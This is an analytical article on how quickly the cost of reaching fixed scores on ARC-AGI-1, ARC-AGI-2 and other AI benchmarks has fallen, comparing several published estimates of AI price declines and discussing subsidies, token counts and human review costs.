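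BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of the public evaluation tasks at $0.0007 each. The team calculated that this is about 11 times cheaper than Luna at low effort after the price cut, although Luna scored nearly five points higher. The comparison also favours BDH-CQ because its $0.0007 pays for 0.85 seconds on a rented Nvidia H200 chip at $3 an hour, whereas Luna's cost is a retail price that may include a profit.

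mvakde trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch in an hour and a half on a single RTX 5090 graphics card. It scored 44% on the public evaluation set for 67 cents in total, including training. Dividing by 400 tasks gives about $0.0017 each, but mvakde no longer uses that figure, because the system learns from the examples in all the tasks together. When he trained it on each task separately, the score fell to 20%. On the other hand, his 67 cents includes the training bill that cost per task leaves out for commercial models.

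Specialisation can also happen outside the model. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) starts with DeepSeek V3.2, a general model, with its reasoning mode turned off. When asked once for an answer, the model solved 15.5% of the public evaluation tasks.

A program built around the same model then raised the score to 57.5% at $0.25 per task. The program calls the model five times to look for patterns in the examples, then makes further calls to turn the findings into Python code, which it checks against the example pairs. Letting the model start new searches when its code failed raised the score to 67.25% at $0.62 per task.

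Moghe and Chin did not train the model on ARC, although its earlier training may have included the public tasks. Their result shows that better organisation can raise a fixed model's score by more than 50 points at a fixed token price, but only by using more tokens. Later the same month, DeepSeek's V4 Flash 0731 scored 89.0% on the harder semi-private set without any such program, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

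## Is ARC-AGI-1 getting cheaper faster than AI in general?

Yes, the cost of scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1 has fallen faster than the cost of AI in general, though the gap is smaller than it first appears. The cost of that score fell 1,300-fold in 19 months. Among estimates for AI in general, the one with the most similar method implies that the cost of a newly reached score falls about 170-fold over the same length of time. Other estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because the researchers measured different things.

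### How fast is AI as a whole getting cheaper?

The research group Epoch AI uses a method similar to the fixed-score cost. Its researchers found the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) put the average fall at 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. Costs fell more slowly for games, at 7- to 10-fold per year, and faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold.

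The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. The cost falls 75-fold per year at first, and 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold per year. They multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model had used on three tests. They then estimated how cost changed over time at a given score, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost.

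Costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 11.7-fold on a mock mathematics competition, and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software). The SWE-bench estimate is weak evidence because it uses only 13 data points and its 90% interval runs from a cost increase of nearly half to a 32-fold fall.

To isolate technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left an improvement of about 3-fold per year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

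The slowest estimate comes from a price index like those used to measure inflation. Zhu (2026) built the index in *The Price of Intelligence* by combining 21,024 posted token prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. It covers the whole market for text and code models, not just the cheapest ones. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token at constant capability fell about 1.7-fold per year (0.51 log points; 95% interval 1.1- to 2.4-fold).

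An earlier version of Zhu's paper gave a figure of 0.73 log points, or about 2.1-fold. That figure included August 2026, the only month for which Zhu took prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index dropped that month, but the median price change among the 203 models priced in both July and August was zero. Zhu concluded that the drop came from the change of source and ended the main series in July.

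The 900-fold figure is older and comes from March 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching a given model's performance was falling 9- to 900-fold per year, depending on the model and the test. For example, matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper per year. These were prices per token, and Epoch warned that the steepest falls were recent and might not last.

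### Comparing like with like

The 75% score on ARC-AGI-1 was new in December 2024, so its fall in cost should be compared with a rate that starts at 75-fold per year and slows from there. Epoch's 13-fold average is the wrong comparison because it mixes new scores with ones that models reached long ago. Roodman and Bye give the rate at the start and after two years, but not in between. The simplest assumption is that the annual factor shrinks by the same percentage every month, about 11%.

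The ARC-AGI-1 record covers 1.61 years. By the end of that time, the rate would have slowed to about 8-fold per year. Because the rates multiply, the right average is the square root of the starting rate times the final rate:

√(75 × 8.07) ≈ 24.6-fold per year

24.6^1.61 ≈ 170-fold in total

The table applies the same 1.61 years to the other estimates, as if each rate had held throughout:

| Estimate | Annual factor | Fall over 1.61 years |
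|---|---|---|
| Zhu, all models, per token | 1.7 | 2.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cheapest models | 5 to 10 | 13× to 41× |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13 | 62× |
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached score | 25 (slowing from 75 to 8) | 170× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest science scores | 31 | 250× |
| ARC-AGI-1 at 75%, from $26 | 86 | 1,300× |

The cost of reaching a fixed score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by a factor five to eight times as large as the two estimates for high or newly reached scores. If o3-preview's run really cost $200, the factor is nearly 60 times as large as the one on Epoch's path.

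The expected fall also depends on how the rate is assumed to change over time. If the rate had stayed at 75-fold for the whole period, the expected fall would be about 1,040-fold, which is also the smallest ARC-AGI-1 fall consistent with rounding in the $0.02. So the cost of scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1 fell about as fast as the cost of a newly reached score normally does, but the fall continued at that rate for 19 months. If the rate normally drops sharply in the first few months and then levels off, the expected fall would be below 170-fold and ARC-AGI-1 would look more unusual.

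If we leave out o3-preview, the cost of scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1 fell about 25-fold between November 2025 and July 2026. On Epoch's path, the cost of a score of that age would have fallen about sixfold. The ARC-AGI-1 cost still fell about four times as much, though over a short period.

However, the fast fall in cost on ARC-AGI-1 isn't strong evidence that the test is unusual, because Epoch's figures average over many scores on several tests, and individual cases vary a lot. In Roodman and Bye's example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. The cost fell 725-fold, or at least 80-fold per year, which is almost the same pace as on ARC-AGI-1.

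Costs have fallen quite differently on other tests. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), Epoch found little change in costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, until they dropped sharply in mid-2026. There is also a selection effect, since people write about ARC-AGI-1 and the GPQA example partly because their costs fell so much. The fall on ARC-AGI-1 seems to be at the fast end of the range for AI tests, but not outside it.

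### Why are the estimates so far apart?

How fast the cost falls depends most on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell 31-fold per year for the highest band and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. An average rate across all levels will therefore be much lower than the rate for a score that was recently a record.

Measuring price per token instead of per task can overstate or understate the saving. Newer reasoning models often have lower prices per token but use far more tokens, so the price per token overstates the saving. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their rates are lower than Epoch's 2025 range, along with a later period and almost ten times as many models per benchmark. On ARC-AGI-1, the price per token understates the saving because o3-preview's successors needed fewer tokens.

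Zhu tracks the whole market while the other studies follow the cheapest models, but Zhu's data suggest this difference isn't the main reason for the rest of the gap. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest token price fell only about 1.6-fold per year, slightly less than the index for the whole market. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell about 2.3-fold per year. But when the series began, 14 models had already passed the lower threshold and seven had passed the higher one, so neither was a new level of performance.

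Zhu could weight prices by actual use in 2025 for 56 models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The estimated fall was 7-fold per year without the weights and 22-fold with them. This subset is small and Zhu used a different version of the method for it, but it suggests that 1.7-fold understates the fall a typical OpenRouter customer experienced that year.

Start and end dates also affect the result, since prices fall in steps. Half of the total change in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Starting one month later lowers the annual fall from 0.51 to 0.43 log points. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall, while the cost of scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1 fell from $0.17 to $0.02.

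Finally, some benchmarks may have leaked into training data. Zhu's capability scale relies on ten older benchmarks to link early models to recent ones. Zhu could test nine of them for signs of leakage, and six of those behaved differently for models released in different years. Leakage would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

Dropping those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but it slowed the estimated fall in price. The size of the change depends on how Zhu handles measurement error in the capability scores:

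| Treatment of measurement error | All ten benchmarks | Without the suspect six | Difference in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's main method | 1.7-fold per year | 1.4-fold | 0.17, could be noise |
| Standard statistical correction | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold | 0.40 |
| No correction | 2.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 0.51 |

A ranking can stay the same while the rate changes because the index depends on how far apart models are as well as their order. Without the suspect benchmarks, buyers appeared to pay much less for each extra unit of capability, so the improvement in new models had less effect on the index.

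Training on ARC puzzles could likewise account for some of the gap between ARC-AGI-1 and the broader estimates.

### A check on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version of the test, shows a similar pattern. ARC Prize measured GPT-5.2 Pro at 54.2% for $15.72 per task in December 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 at 61.4% for $0.04 per task, about 390 times cheaper, at the end of July 2026. The DeepSeek model scored 56.0% at high effort, one setting below the maximum, so reaching 54.2% probably cost slightly less than $0.04 per task.

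On Epoch's path, a new score would become about 12 times cheaper to reach in its first seven and a half months. The fall on ARC-AGI-2 was much larger, partly because it started from GPT-5.2 Pro, a premium product whose output tokens cost 12 times as much as the standard model's. Dividing out that whole premium still leaves a 33-fold fall.

This makes it unlikely that the cost of ARC-AGI-1 fell only because the test was old and models had nearly solved it, but training on ARC-style puzzles could still be a cause.

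This span is too short to annualise, because it compares an expensive record-holder with one of the cheapest models on sale. Annualising it would give a fall in cost of more than 10,000-fold a year, and the same score would cost around a tenth of a cent by December 2026.

Epoch's 2025 data contain a similar case. Matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 that December, when Microsoft released Phi 4, a small model. Annualising this 62-fold fall gives a rate of more than 1,000-fold per year, but that rate depends on the timing of a single release.

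### Does a cheaper answer mean cheaper work?

Companies rarely pay for a benchmark answer alone. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader named Mira argued that the cost of open-ended work also includes retries, supporting software, checks on the output, and a person to sign off on the result. Mira expected these costs to fall much more slowly than 13-fold per year.

Suppose an AI's answer costs $26 and a person then spends $10 worth of time checking it. If the answer becomes 1,300 times cheaper, at $0.02, the total cost of the job falls from $36 to $10.02, which is only 3.6 times cheaper.

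Much of the surrounding work also consists of tokens, so when a model retries a task or checks another model's output, those steps get cheaper too. The fall in cost also extends beyond short puzzles and exam questions. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 analysis by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, used an index in which multi-step tasks carry 34% of the weight and coding 24%. At one fixed level of that index, the cost per task fell 56-fold, from $1.22 in February to $0.022 in August.

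That reply doesn't cover human review, and Mira is probably right about jobs where review makes up most of the cost. There isn't enough data to tell how fast the total cost is falling. Zhu tried to build an index of the price per completed task, but had token counts from only one date, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. The three versions of the index differ even on whether the price rose or fell, and all are consistent with no change.

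Zhu has also withdrawn the per-task result in the paper's first version because the data do not establish it. The data do not contradict Epoch either, since they include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier.

The cost of meeting a fixed standard can only start falling once a model meets it, and for some work none has. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

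### Are investors paying for the fall?

Another reader, Nils H. Lehr, pointed out that AI companies are losing a lot of investors' money. If they sell below cost, some of the fall in price comes from that subsidy rather than from better technology. Lehr expected the curve to be much flatter with those losses added back.

A steady subsidy would not affect the trend, though. If a company always sells tokens at half of what they cost to produce, the old and new prices are both halved, and the ratio between them stays the same. For subsidies alone to produce a 13-fold annual fall in price, the ratio of production cost to price would have to grow 13-fold every year.

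Open-weight models offer some evidence on whether the gap has widened. Any hosting company can sell access to them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of open-weight models fell 4.6-fold per year, compared with 5.3-fold for all models. On the mathematics test, the cost fell 4.7-fold per year for open-weight models and 11.7-fold for all models.

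Shrinking profits or growing subsidies could therefore explain much of the fall in price in mathematics, but little of it in science. The intervals around all four numbers are wide and overlap, and investors may be subsidising some hosting companies too. Still, subsidies are unlikely to be the main cause of a more than fourfold yearly fall where sellers have little room to overcharge.

### The best results still cost a lot

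While any given score gets cheaper, the cost of the best available score has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top model on their three tests grew 3- to 18-fold per year. In their example, prices fall 10-fold but one more point of accuracy takes 100 times as much computation, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. On GPQA Diamond, they found that progress at a constant cost was about half as fast as progress overall.

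Frontier results can be expensive. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the version made of interactive games. That run cost $26,098, compared with about $2 for DeepSeek's whole run on ARC-AGI-1.

Spending more did not improve Astra's score. At medium effort it cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, because it needed more actions to finish each game. When ARC Prize switched to software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817.

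Epoch AI argued that high costs at the frontier may not last long for any particular ability. It was replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had stressed that companies must pay for a model's reasoning every time they use it. The larger o3-preview run fits Epoch AI's argument well, since DeepSeek's $2 run beat its score 19 months later.
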